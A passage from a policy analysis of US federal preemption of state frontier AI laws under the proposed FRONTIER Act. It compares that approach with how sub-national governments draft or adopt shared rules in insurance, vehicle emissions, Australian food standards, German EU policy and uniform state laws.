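The clause would have little purpose under Section 9 as introduced, because California could no longer enforce its own reporting duty. Under a floor, it could be valuable. Developers would file one report under one standard, but California could still punish a late report and could withdraw the designation if the federal standard became too weak. This seems better than a ceiling for anyone mainly worried about paperwork, because it avoids duplicate reports without ending state enforcement.

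### State attorneys general as enforcers

The bill gives states no special role in interpreting the Act. The Under Secretary would have to publish proposed rules and take comments, so California could comment on a draft just as any company or citizen could. Expert panels could advise on verifiers' licences, but the bill reserves no seats on them for state officials.

The states would have a larger role in enforcement. Any state attorney general could opt in to receive developers' incident reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use. Those who opted in could also sue developers for breaches of the transparency, audit and verification duties, seeking an injunction and penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. If a developer reported stolen weights ten days late, Ohio's attorney general could ask a court for as much as $10 million.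 The bill does not specify whether states would keep the penalties.

Letting states enforce the federal law would give most of them more power, because all fifty could enforce it and only three have frontier laws of their own to enforce today. Lori Trahan's office argued in June that with several enforcers, the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". It compared this to the federal law on children's online privacy, which state attorneys general can also enforce.

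But the federal government could take control of most state cases. A state attorney general would have to send the US Attorney General a copy of the complaint before filing it, or at the same time if earlier notice was not feasible. The US Attorney General could then intervene, argue any point and appeal. A state could not sue while a federal case over the same violation was pending. If the state had sued first, a federal case would suspend the state's. The state could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits.

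This would be reasonable if the federal government were keen to enforce the law, since a developer shouldn't have to defend the same late report in several courts at once. But a federal administration friendly to a developer could sue after Ohio did, settle for a small sum and possibly end Ohio's case as well. To guard against this, Congress could let the state object to a settlement, or let the state continue its own case if the federal one produced no penalty.

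The opt-in also depends on the Under Secretary. Attorneys general would opt in under federal regulations, but the bill says only that the Under Secretary "may" write them, while it sets a 180-day deadline for the rules on frameworks. An Under Secretary who disliked state enforcement could write none. A state could argue that the Act itself grants the right, but it might spend years in court establishing that. Changing "may" to "shall" and adding a deadline would remove much of the risk.

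State officials would have no part in the bill's strongest power, which is to suspend a model by emergency order. Only the US Attorney General could enforce such an order, and only in the federal district court in Washington. State attorneys general who had opted in could challenge a developer's redactions in a verifier's report only by asking the Under Secretary to review them.

### The dispute over a floor

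Part of the sponsors' case for preemption is that transparency, auditing and whistleblower standards "can be better implemented at the federal level", as Lori Trahan's office argued in June. This is plausible for stolen model weights and cyberattacks, which no single state can investigate well, but it doesn't explain why states should be unable to add to federal rules.

Preemption was probably a concession to win Republican support for the FRONTIER Act in a House with a Republican majority. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, called it "not perfect" but wanted one that could "actually pass this Congress", according to Jay Obernolte's office. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which makes that concession harder to justify in the House.

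The 203 state lawmakers who wrote to Congress on 16 June asked it to remove the entire preemption clause from the broader June draft. The group was bipartisan, with 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They argued that a freeze would restrict legislators while AI advanced quickly, and they expected the industry to "weaponize such a provision in court" against state measures, as Broadband Breakfast reported. The July bill addresses some of their concerns by protecting more kinds of state law, but their prediction about lawsuits still looks sound. The disputed meaning of "new" and the loose definition of an incident would both give companies grounds to sue.

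Schruers, of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), defended a single national standard at the December panel, Keith reports. He warned that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent requirements could be especially costly for smaller businesses. He wanted lawmakers to define what an AI audit measures before requiring one, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

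His point about audits is good. If two states required audits against different standards, a developer could pay for both and learn little from the second. The argument about small businesses is weak for frontier rules, because the audit duties apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, Broadband Breakfast reports. The estimate covers state AI laws in general and relies on CCIA's own assumptions, so it is poor evidence about a clause that affects a handful of developers.

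Writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Butler proposed an alternative that comes close to a floor in practice, a strong federal law with ordinary conflict preemption. A developer can obey both a federal rule requiring yearly audits and a state rule requiring them every six months, so the two do not directly conflict and the state rule would normally survive. But courts can also strike down a state law that gets in the way of Congress's aims, even where a company could obey both laws. An explicit floor would protect the states better because it would make clear to courts that Congress wanted stricter state rules to stand.

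Some specialists accepted the July bill but asked for changes. In a press release that Capitol Releases published, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, praised the bill but pointed to flaws that still needed fixing. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called it the strongest federal proposal so far but also saw room for improvement. This position is reasonable if the alternative is no federal law, but it is less persuasive for California, which already has enforceable rules that it could lose.

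A floor seems the better choice for frontier models because few companies would have to follow the stricter state rules, the existing state laws are already similar, and the technology may change faster than Congress can amend a permanent ceiling. States have also used ceilings, though. California's SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, because the state's legislators did not want dozens of local versions.

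Trahan may have trouble passing a floor even with Democratic majorities. Lau and colleagues give the party 56 seats in the new Senate, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so she would need at least four Republicans. She would also need the signature of the president, whose White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A floor would not guarantee one. At the December panel, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year.

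## National laws that give sub-national governments the drafting

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors used the states' wording without giving the states any right to draft or amend the federal text. Several older laws do give sub-national governments such a right. Congress has twice asked state insurance regulators to write health insurance rules, and it lets California set its own vehicle emission standards. Ministers from Australia's states can send back or reject national food standards, and Germany's 16 states, the Länder, help settle the country's position on EU laws. The most important part of these arrangements is usually what happens when the drafters miss a deadline or the national government dislikes their text.

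### Medicare supplement policies

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, leaves patients to pay part of many bills, and private "Medigap" policies cover some of that share. By 1990 insurers were selling so many combinations of benefits that buyers could hardly compare them. Congress decided to allow no more than ten standard packages and asked the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) to design them. The statute, in the Social Security Administration's *Certification of Medicare Supplemental Health Insurance Policies*, sets out the process.

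1. The NAIC had nine months from enactment to revise its existing model regulation.
2. If it missed the deadline, the Secretary of Health and Human Services had another nine months to write a regulation instead.
3. Whoever did the drafting had to consult a working group that balanced insurers, consumer groups and Medicare beneficiaries.
4. States had a year from the adoption of the text to put it into state law. States whose legislatures were not due to meet in 1992 could have longer.
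5. In a state that failed to act, insurers could sell only policies that the Secretary had certified, with a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation.

The NAIC adopted its text on 30 July 1991, less than a week before the deadline. No federal official had to approve it, because the statute made the NAIC's regulation the federal standard if it arrived on time and met Congress's conditions. Those conditions capped the number of packages and required a core set of benefits in all of them, so the commissioners were mostly choosing what else each package would contain.

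Under the statute, insurers must expect to pay out at least 65% of premiums as benefits on individual policies and 75% on group policies, and a state may require more. A state may not approve a package outside the standard set, but it may let an insurer add new benefits to a standard package. This division is sensible because buyers can compare policies only if the packages are the same everywhere, while a higher payout requirement in one state does not confuse buyers in another.

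The NAIC also kept a role in amendments, because the same process starts again when Medicare's benefits change and the Secretary decides, in consultation with the NAIC, that the standards must change too. After Congress added drug coverage in 2003, it told the Secretary to ask the NAIC for new standards. An archived copy of *Certification of Medicare supplemental health insurance policies* reproduces the subsection with this instruction.

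Federal officials sometimes adjust the NAIC's text. HCFA (1998), the agency that then ran Medicare, corrected a drafting error in one NAIC revision that conflicted with federal law, and clarified which hospital copayments the core benefits must cover. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Recognition of Revised NAIC Model Standards for Regulation of Medicare Supplemental Insurance* accepted the NAIC's August 2016 text as the applicable standard, again with clarifications. State regulators were therefore still writing the rule 25 years after Congress first asked for the ten packages.

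### The medical loss ratio

In 2010 Congress gave the NAIC a narrower job with less control over the result. The Affordable Care Act requires health insurers to spend a minimum share of premiums, called the medical loss ratio, on medical care and on improving its quality. The minimum is usually 80% for individual and small-employer plans and 85% for large-employer plans, and insurers that fall short must pay rebates to their customers.

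A lot of money depends on the definitions. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million from individual customers and spends $77 million on their care. Leaving aside taxes and other adjustments, it owes $3 million in rebates. If it also spends $4 million on a nurse telephone line, and the rules count that as quality improvement, its ratio is 81% and it owes nothing.

Congress asked the NAIC to write these definitions by 31 December 2010, "subject to the certification of the Secretary", according to the text in LegalFix's *Bringing down the cost of health care coverage*. The rebate programme began on 1 January 2011. NAIC's *Project History* (2010) explains that the methods also had to allow for the special circumstances of smaller plans, newer plans and different types of plans.

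The NAIC sent its model regulation to the Secretary on 27 October, and the department published its own rule on 1 December, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2010). The firm says the department adopted the NAIC's recommendations "in principle", while GAO, Congress's audit agency, says it adopted all of them "in full". The two descriptions are compatible, because the department accepted what the NAIC had written and added provisions on matters the model did not cover, such as "mini-med" plans with very low limits on benefits.

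Unlike the Medigap law, this law did not name a replacement drafter. If the NAIC had failed, the Secretary would probably have relied on a general power to write enforcement regulations. The states also did not need to enact anything, because the definitions took effect as a federal regulation. That saved at least a year, but it left the department in control of later changes.

The state commissioners had supplied the definitions, but within a year they were lobbying over them like other interested groups. Insurers had to count the commissions they paid to agents and brokers as administrative costs, which made it harder to reach the minimum ratio. In November 2011 a divided NAIC passed a resolution urging Congress and the department to give agents and brokers some relief. The department's final rule the next month still counted commissions as administrative costs.

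### California's vehicle standards

The Clean Air Act lets a single state draft its own emission standards for new vehicles. Federal law has barred states from setting such standards since 1967, but under the U.S. Code's *State standards*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must waive the ban for a state that had adopted its own standards before 30 March 1966, which in practice means California.

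California first writes a standard and determines that its standards are, "in the aggregate, at least as protective" as the federal ones. EPA then gives notice and an opportunity for a public hearing. It must grant the waiver unless it finds that California's determination was arbitrary, that the state does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards conflict with the Act's requirements for federal vehicle standards, which include giving manufacturers enough time to develop the technology. The waiver section sets no deadline for EPA, so the agency can delay a standard by not deciding.

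The phrase "in the aggregate" would be useful under a federal floor for AI, where a state law could be stricter in some respects and looser in others. Under the Clean Air Act, California compares its standards as a whole with the federal ones and makes the first judgment itself. EPA can reject that judgment only if it is arbitrary, so disagreeing with it is not enough.

Since 1977, the U.S. Code's *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas* has let another state with a federally approved air quality plan adopt standards identical to those for which California has a waiver. Both states must adopt them at least two years before the model year begins. The second state may not change the standards in a way that forces manufacturers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the federal and the Californian versions, so manufacturers face at most two sets of standards however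 many states join.

This arrangement gave California great influence. In *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cited a count of more than 100 waivers and said that EPA had fully refused only one. The first federal emission standards borrowed heavily from California's. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. The state's air regulator estimated that states following them accounted for 39.7% of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles.

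But the copying states have no say in the text. If New York wants a slightly different limit, it can either persuade California to change its standard or accept the federal one. The copying states' standards also depend on California's waiver, as became clear in 2025.

### The attack on the waivers

The Congressional Review Act lets Congress repeal a recent agency rule by simple majority, without the 60 Senate votes that most bills need. Repeal also stops the agency from issuing substantially the same rule again unless a new law allows it. Until 2025, EPA treated California's waivers as orders that decide a particular case, which the Act does not cover.

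In February 2025 EPA reclassified three waivers as rules and sent them to Congress. GAO and the Senate Parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's procedures, considered waivers to be orders rather than rules, according to Mondaq's *Clearing The Air*. Congress voted to repeal the three anyway, and President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June. One of the waivers had allowed California to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035.

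California and ten other states that had copied at least one of the affected standards sued the same day, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. They argue that EPA had no power to relabel the waivers and that the repeal violated the Congressional Review Act and the Constitution. The case is still pending and may be hard to win. At a February 2026 hearing, the judge said that certain claims faced "a significant challenge" because of an earlier appeals court decision, according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*.

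EPA tried again in June 2026, telling Congress that four more waivers, one of them granted in 2009, were rules. This time California sued before Congress voted. EPA argued in court that it had not changed the waivers' status. On 2 September Judge Beryl Howell said the agency was asking the court to engage in "Orwellian doublethink" and ordered it to restore the earlier position while the case continues, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Bars EPA Effort to Send California Vehicle Emissions Rules to Congress* (2026).

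Goldberg (2026) reports in *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ* that the administration wants the appeals court to overturn the order on the ground that Howell intruded on Congress's authority. Senior Senate Republicans made a similar request on 4 November. Shepardson (2026) reports in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* that the Senate has in any case effectively run out of time to vote on the measures this year.

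California's position was secure for decades because successive administrations and Congresses mostly respected it. But each of its standards depends on a separate federal waiver decision, which opponents can attack. A floor written into a frontier AI law would be safer than a waiver in this respect. States would not need an agency's permission to exceed it, and Congress could remove the floor only by amending the law, which would normally take 60 votes in the Senate.

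### Food standards in Australia and New Zealand

In Australia's food system, a national agency drafts the rules and a meeting of governments decides whether to accept them, which reverses the order in the American insurance laws. The agency, Food Standards Australia New Zealand (FSANZ), works under a 1991 Australian federal statute and a treaty with New Zealand. The Food Ministers' Meeting, which decides on the rules, consists of ministers from the Australian federal government, the six states, the two self-governing territories and New Zealand. Each of the ten governments has one vote, so the others can outvote the federal minister.

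Anyone can apply to change a standard, and FSANZ can also start the process itself. It assesses the evidence, consults the public and drafts the text, normally within nine months of starting work on an ordinary application. When its board approves a draft, the ministers have 60 days to ask for a review. Unless they do, the draft becomes part of the joint Food Standards Code. If they ask for a review, FSANZ has three months, or longer if the ministers allow it, to confirm, change or withdraw the draft. The ministers may then accept, amend or reject the result. FSANZ can also adopt an urgent standard first and assess it fully afterwards.

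The Australian states and territories have agreed to apply the Code through their own food laws, so their legislatures don't vote on each new standard. State authorities and local councils do most of the enforcement. New Zealand adopts joint standards under its own law and may opt out for exceptional reasons of health, safety, trade, environment or culture. The joint system covers labelling and composition, but New Zealand makes its own rules on matters such as hygiene.

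The ministers have used these powers. In March 2020 they asked FSANZ to reconsider its design for a pregnancy warning on alcohol, partly because of the cost to producers of printing it in several colours. FSANZ kept the colours but changed the words "health warning" to "pregnancy warning", and the ministers accepted the new version in July. In 2015 they rejected a standard that would have allowed the sale of food made from low-THC hemp seed, even though FSANZ had found it safe. They wanted more evidence on issues such as roadside drug testing, and the food did not become legal until late 2017.

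The hemp case seems more like a proper check on an agency that had looked mainly at food safety than needless delay by politicians, because state governments run the police forces that carry out roadside tests. But it took more than two extra years to legalise a food that the agency already considered safe. A similar delay over a rule on stolen model weights would be much harder to defend.

Australian governments have also worked together on AI, but only on their own use of it. In June 2024 federal, state and territory ministers released the *National Framework for the Assurance of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. It applies Australia's eight AI ethics principles to public agencies and covers governance, data, risk, technical standards and purchasing. Each government decides how to implement it. The framework does not regulate frontier developers, and it has no computing threshold,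 incident-reporting requirement or penalties. It would affect a developer only when selling to an agency that had written it into a contract.

### The Bundesrat and EU decisions

Germany gives its states a stronger constitutional position. State governments appoint the members of the Bundesrat and tell them how to vote. Each state has three to six of the 69 votes, depending on population, and must cast them as a block. Decisions need 35 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

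Many decisions that German legislatures once made are now made in the EU, where the federal government normally represents Germany. To compensate the Länder, Article 23 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires the federal government to inform the Bundesrat about EU proposals as early as possible and let it comment before settling Germany's position. The weight of those comments depends on the subject.

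| Subject of the EU proposal | Weight of the Bundesrat's view |
|---|---|
| A federal subject that affects the interests of the Länder | The federal government takes it into account |
| Mainly the legislative powers of the Länder, their authorities or their procedures | The federal government must give it decisive weight, within limits |
| Mainly schools, culture or broadcasting, where the Länder alone legislate | A representative of the Länder exercises Germany's rights in the negotiations |

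For proposals in the middle row, a cooperation law requires the federal government and the Bundesrat to seek a compromise if they disagree. If that fails, the Bundesrat can insist on its view with two thirds of its votes (46 of 69). The federal government keeps responsibility for the country as a whole, and it must consent if the result could raise federal spending or reduce revenue.

Rules on frontier models probably belong in the top row. They regulate companies across the whole economy, a field in which the federation may legislate, and the AI Office enforces them without involving Land authorities. The Bundesrat can therefore ask the federal government to support stricter duties on developers but could hardly compel it to. The Bundesrat gave its opinion on the Commission's proposed AI Act in September 2021, when the text had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added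 those later, so the opinion was of limited use on the most important provisions.

The Bundesrat also reviews the German bill to implement the AI Act, which the federal cabinet approved in February 2026. The bill makes the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, the main market surveillance authority. Under Article 76 of the Basic Law, a government bill goes first to the Bundesrat, which normally has six weeks to comment. After the Bundestag, the elected chamber, passes the bill, it returns to the Bundesrat for a vote. A law that sets binding procedures for Land authorities may need the Bundesrat's consent. Otherwise the Bundesrat can only object, and the Bundestag can override the objection.

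This gives the Länder a chance to defend their own authorities, but no control over frontier developers. The implementing law sets out which German bodies enforce the AI Act and how they work together. The duties on providers of general-purpose models come from the EU regulation, which applies directly in Germany. Even a unanimous Bundesrat could not use the implementing law to add an audit requirement for those models.

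### What would work for frontier AI

A deadline with a federal fallback would be the easiest of these features to copy. Congress has sometimes given the NAIC far less than nine months. In 1988, after changing Medicare's benefits, Congress gave the NAIC 90 days to amend the Medigap model, and the Secretary another 60 if the NAIC failed. The NAIC finished in 81 days, which is evidence against the usual objection that a joint body would be slow. If Congress enacted a frontier law on 1 July 2027, the two timetables would give the following dates.

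| Step | On the 1988 timetable | On the 1990 timetable |
|---|---|---|
| States' draft due | 29 September 2027 | 1 April 2028 |
| Federal text due if the states fail | 28 November 2027 | 1 January 2029 |

The shorter timetable would end a month before the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline for federal rules on safety frameworks. It is probably too optimistic for a first draft, because in 1988 the NAIC was amending an existing text, but it might be realistic for later updates.

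A state council for frontier AI would need majority voting as well as a deadline, because a federal fallback does not guarantee that the states will agree. Suppose three states want developers to report incidents within 2, 5 and 12 days, and all three expect the federal official to choose 7 if they fail to agree. The state that wants 12 days will reject anything shorter than 7, and the other two will reject anything longer. If all three must agree, they will miss the deadline and get the federal rule. With a majority vote, the first two could settle on 5 days.

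The bigger obstacle is that no such council exists. When Congress turned to the NAIC, the association was more than a century old and had permanent staff, members from every state and a model regulation ready to amend. Only three states have frontier laws, and their officials have no joint secretariat. New York has a slight advantage because its new AI office is in the Department of Financial Services, whose head already represents the state in the NAIC. Congress would have to fund a council and decide whether all 50 states should have an equal vote, even though most have never tried to write frontier rules.

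A council's first task should be limited, closer to defining the loss ratio than to designing the Medigap packages. It could define what counts as a critical safety incident, or what a compliance audit has to measure. A working group of developers, independent researchers and public representatives could supply the technical knowledge that state officials lack.

Federal certification should probably stay as well, even though it weakens the states. The NAIC is legally a private association, and a similar AI council might be one too. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a private company's role in running a federal telephone subsidy, partly because the Federal Communications Commission kept final authority over decisions. A council whose text became federal law without federal approval would be open to a constitutional challenge. Congress could limit the federal official's discretion by requiring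 a decision within 30 days and published reasons for any change.

The Medigap law is the better guide to amendments. A frontier law could let the council propose changes before the Under Secretary of Commerce's yearly review of the framework requirements. Without that power, the states could end up in the same position as the NAIC over brokers' commissions. A lighter check, based on the Australian procedure, could give the states 60 days to demand a review if the Under Secretary wanted to raise the computing threshold.

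The case for copying the requirement that every state enact the text is much weaker. Insurance regulators deal with policies sold to their own residents, but an AI developer usually trains one model and offers it nationwide. Having all fifty states enact the text would take years and add little if the definitions already applied as federal regulation.

For the same reason, the Clean Air Act's copying rule would do less for AI than it does for cars. A manufacturer can send cleaner cars to California than to Texas, but a frontier developer that commissions an extra audit for California has also audited the model that Texans use. If other states copied California's law exactly, they would mainly gain the power to enforce it themselves. The ban on a "third vehicle" would still reassure companies worried about a patchwork of state laws. A two-year wait, however, would be far too long, because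 most of the models the rule was written for would be out of date before it took effect.

Under Article 23, a German Land that wants stricter treatment of frontier models can already work through the Bundesrat to influence the federal government and, through it, Germany's vote in the Council of the EU. It would have to persuade enough other Länder to reach 35 votes before the federal government settles its position. US states have no real equivalent. The Senate represents states, but voters elect its members, and state governments cannot tell them how to vote.

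## What makes many governments adopt the same rule

Only three US states have frontier AI laws, and the last two largely copied the first. US insurance regulators and commercial lawyers have tried for more than a century to get every state to adopt identical rules. Their few successes were helped by factors such as a federal threat, a penalty imposed by other states, business demand for the rule, or the rule being very easy to adopt.

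### A federal threat with a deadline

In 1871 the NAIC's first president pledged to make state insurance rules "uniform across the country", according to the Council of Insurance Agents & Brokers' *Insurance Producer Licensing from NARAB to Now* (2014). By 1999 the association had written two model acts on licensing insurance agents, but the states had enacted neither uniformly. States that change or reject an NAIC model often argue that local conditions such as hurricane risk call for different rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *Insurance Agent Licensing* (2013) explains.

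Congress then passed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial reform law, on 12 November 1999. It provided for a National Association of Registered Agents and Brokers, which would license agents who sold insurance outside their home state. The states could prevent its creation if a majority of the country's 56 insurance jurisdictions (the states, the District of Columbia and five territories), or 29, enacted uniform or reciprocal licensing laws within three years. Under a reciprocal law, a state licenses an agent from elsewhere who shows a valid home licence and pays a fee, without requiring its own exam.

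The threat made the NAIC speed up work on a new model act, which it adopted in January 2000 (NAIC, *Modern Producer Licensing*). By June 2001, 25 legislatures had enacted reciprocal laws, and bills in 11 more states were waiting for a governor's signature (Insurance Journal, 2001). In September 2002, two months before the deadline, the NAIC certified 35 jurisdictions, six more than the law required (PropertyCasualty360, *Agency Licensing Reform Battle Is Far From Complete*, 2002), and the national body was not created.

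The states had chosen reciprocity, the easier of the two options, which let each keep its own rules for its own agents. The NAIC's later attempt to standardise those rules was half-hearted. The Council of Insurance Agents & Brokers counted about 17 of the NAIC's 42 "uniform" licensing standards that set no single requirement. One of them leaves the rules on retaking a failed exam to be "determined by each state". The Council represents brokers and was campaigning for a national licensing body at the time, so it had a motive to stress the gaps. But the NAIC's *State Licensing Handbook* concedes much the same, urging every state to adopt the model without deviation because "true uniformity cannot be achieved until that happens".

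The threat was also flawed because once 29 jurisdictions complied, the other 27 had nothing to fear. Congress avoided this problem in 2010, when it wanted states to join a national online system for licensing brokers of surplus lines insurance, which is coverage from insurers not licensed in the state. Any state that stayed out risked losing its own licensing fees. By January 2014, every state except Washington was using the system.

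A threat does much less to make states adopt the same rule if adopting it would not remove the threat. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 made no exception for states that agreed on a common text, so it gave them a reason to fight Congress but not to agree with each other.

### Certification that other states rely on

The NAIC has more influence over the laws meant to keep insurers solvent. After several large insurers failed in the 1980s and Congress began asking whether states could supervise the industry, the association set up an accreditation programme. A review team visits each state's insurance department every five years and checks that the state has the required solvency laws, enough qualified staff and sound procedures for examining companies. All 50 states are now accredited.

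States try to keep their insurance departments accredited because insurers sell in many states but normally face a full financial examination only from their home state. Suppose Ohio examines an insurer based in Columbus that sells in 30 other states. Under an NAIC model law, those states may accept Ohio's report if Ohio's department is accredited or if accredited examiners took part. If Ohio lost its accreditation, each of those states could insist on its own examination at the company's expense. Ohio's insurers would then have good reason to complain to the state legislature, where they have some influence.

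This pressure is weakest on the largest states. New York lost its accreditation in 1993 because its legislature had not enacted some of the required laws, and it stayed out of the programme for years. Insurers stayed in New York, presumably because the market was too big to leave and other regulators still trusted the state's examiners.

### Businesses that want the rule

The Uniform Law Commission, whose members are lawyers appointed by the states, has drafted "uniform acts" for state legislatures since 1892. It has no accreditation programme or federal threat behind it, and legislatures are free to ignore its acts, as they usually do. Well under half the states adopt a typical act, and many acts have been adopted by fewer than ten.

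The main exception is the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods, bank payments, secured loans and similar transactions. The commission wrote it with the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Pennsylvania enacted the code in 1953, but no other state followed for four years. In New York, the country's financial centre, the state's law revision commission studied the text line by line and concluded in 1956 that it needed substantial revision. The drafters revised it, and Massachusetts enacted the new version in 1957. New York followed in 1962, and by 1968 every state except Louisiana had the code. Louisiana has since adopted most of it, though not the article on sales.

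Commercial demand explains much of this success. A bank in Chicago that lent against machinery in Georgia wanted to know that its claim would be enforceable there, and each state that adopted the code made lending across state lines a little cheaper. Careful drafting mattered too, because New York's approval, which followed a three-year study, reassured legislatures that could not afford such a study themselves.

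The same organisations failed when businesses were indifferent or divided. They amended the code's article on sales in 2003, but no state adopted the amendments, and the organisations withdrew them in 2011. The clearest comparison is between two acts that the Uniform Law Commission approved in 1999. One gave electronic signatures the same legal force as handwritten ones, and 49 states have adopted it. The other set rules for software licences, but consumer groups, librarians and many state attorneys general thought the rules too generous to software companies. Only Virginia and Maryland adopted it, and several other states passed laws to protect their residents from it.

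Larry Ribstein and Bruce Kobayashi tested the role of demand in *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws* (1996). They classified about a hundred of the commission's acts by whether uniformity was likely to save people money, then compared how many states had adopted each. Acts for which uniformity had an obvious benefit, such as those on dealings across state lines, were adopted by more states than acts on problems people could solve themselves, for example by choosing in a contract which state's law applies. The result is plausible, but it depends on Ribstein and Kobayashi's own judgement of where uniformity is useful, and both were already sceptical of central drafting.

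In a second study from 1996, Ribstein and Kobayashi looked at limited liability companies, which protect their owners from the firm's debts. Nearly every state legislated on these companies before the commission's uniform act could have much influence. Comparing the statutes provision by provision, they found that the states had converged mainly on points where differences would have been costly. This seems to me the most relevant result for frontier AI, because the legislatures became fairly uniform by copying each other, without any joint body.

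Joint drafting also has a drawback. Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott argued in *The Political Economy of Private Legislatures* (1995) that bodies such as the commission tend to produce vague standards when interest groups disagree, and precise rules mainly when one group dominates. A precise uniform rule may therefore be a sign that an industry got what it wanted.

### Guidance that needs no vote

The NAIC's most recent success is its model bulletin on how insurers use AI systems, which it adopted on 4 December 2023. Under it, insurers are to keep a written programme covering governance, risk management and outside suppliers. By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to the NAIC (2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas had insurance rules or guidance of their own.

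Guidance spreads quickly because an insurance commissioner can issue it without asking the legislature. It is also hard to object to when it restates existing law. The NAIC model bulletin reminds insurers that laws such as the ban on unfair trade practices still apply when software makes the decision, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery explains. Most of the states that adopted the bulletin made few or no material changes, according to Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025).

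States take much longer to enact a model statute than to adopt a bulletin. Fifteen months after the NAIC adopted a model law on insurers' data security in October 2017, only South Carolina, Ohio and Michigan had enacted it, while the AI bulletin had reached 23 states and the District of Columbia in about the same time. The data security law spread slowly although the US Treasury had warned that it would ask Congress to step in if the states did not act within five years.

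But adoption of the bulletin has almost stopped. The NAIC lists 21 adoptions in 2024, four in 2025 and none in the first four months of 2026. The commissioners who found it easy to sign did so early, and ease of adoption doesn't persuade the rest. Three of the four most populous states have their own rules.

Governments that can adopt a rule easily may also do little to carry it out. As of May 2025, the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) had seen no significant enforcement in the adopting states. State regulators were still working on implementation in April 2026, according to *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026).

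### Why governments copy each other

Political scientists who study how policies spread usually distinguish four mechanisms. Governments may learn from results elsewhere, compete for business or residents, imitate a prominent government without looking closely at the results, or respond to coercion from a higher level.

Charles Shipan and Craig Volden looked for all four mechanisms in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008). They followed three kinds of anti-smoking rule, including restrictions on smoking in restaurants, in the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000. They measured learning by the share of a state's population that already lived under similar local rules, and imitation by whether the nearest larger city had acted. Competition meant the risk that diners would go to a neighbouring town, and coercion meant state laws that covered the subject or barred cities from acting.

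They found evidence of all four. Imitation faded faster than the others, and large cities were better at learning and less likely to simply imitate. But the measures are open to doubt, because a city that acts after many others in its state may have studied their results or may just have noticed that the rule had become normal.

Volden came closer to isolating learning in a 2006 study of children's health insurance. He compared pairs of states and found that they were more likely to copy programmes that had reduced the number of uninsured poor children. Evidence of this kind requires a measurable result, which many policies lack. In 2008, Volden, Michael Ting and Daniel Carpenter used a mathematical model to show that governments facing the same problem can adopt the same policy at about the same time without influencing each other.

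The frontier laws share too much wording for their similarity to be pure coincidence, but the wording does not show why legislators copied. They could hardly have learned from the effects of California's law, because New York agreed to align its own law with it before it applied, and Illinois passed its bill only about five months later. Legislators may have drawn the political lesson that a governor would sign such a law and developers would tolerate it. They may also have been imitating the state where most of the industry is based, or hurrying to act before Congress stopped them.

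### Adopting a rule and carrying it out

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it became law in all 27 member states at once, without a vote in any national parliament. Each government still had to name, by 2 August 2025, the authorities that would enforce the rules for AI systems.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries in March 2026. Three were still awaiting final national adoption, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. By 17 June, nine states had designated both kinds of authority that the Act requires, 12 had partly done so and six had designated neither, according to a tracker run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. By November, 11 states had designated both, judging by figures reported in *Oikonomikos Tachydromos*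 (2026), a Greek business daily. The two counts use slightly different tests, since the tracker lists Hungary as finished and the November count does not.

Every member state had therefore adopted the rule on the first day, but only about 41% had implemented it 15 months after the deadline. Some of the delay comes from the size of the task. Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland gave the work to some 15 existing bodies. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (2026) reports that most other governments have also chosen to spread it among existing regulators. Poland decided to create a new commission, which takes longer.

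The Commission can take late governments to court, but it chooses when to start and tends to be slow. In November 2026 it opened cases against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for missing the 30 December 2023 deadline to name authorities under the EU's deforestation law, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). At that pace, the first cases about the AI Act would open in June 2028. By contrast, American states facing the 1999 licensing deadline knew when they would lose power, and no official had to decide to enforce the deadline.

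Not every government would fear a takeover. American insurance commissioners wanted to keep agent licensing, but a small country with few AI specialists may be glad to hand supervision to Brussels. When the Commission criticised Estonia for its delay in developing an AI supervision framework, the responsible minister, Liisa Pakosta, replied that the best solution would be central oversight at EU level, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*.

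These gaps do little direct harm to the rules on frontier models, which the AI Office enforces itself. They matter more for products built on other companies' models and for the expertise that governments can bring to the AI Board.

### How frontier AI scores

On these conditions, a common frontier law has poor prospects of reaching most US states.

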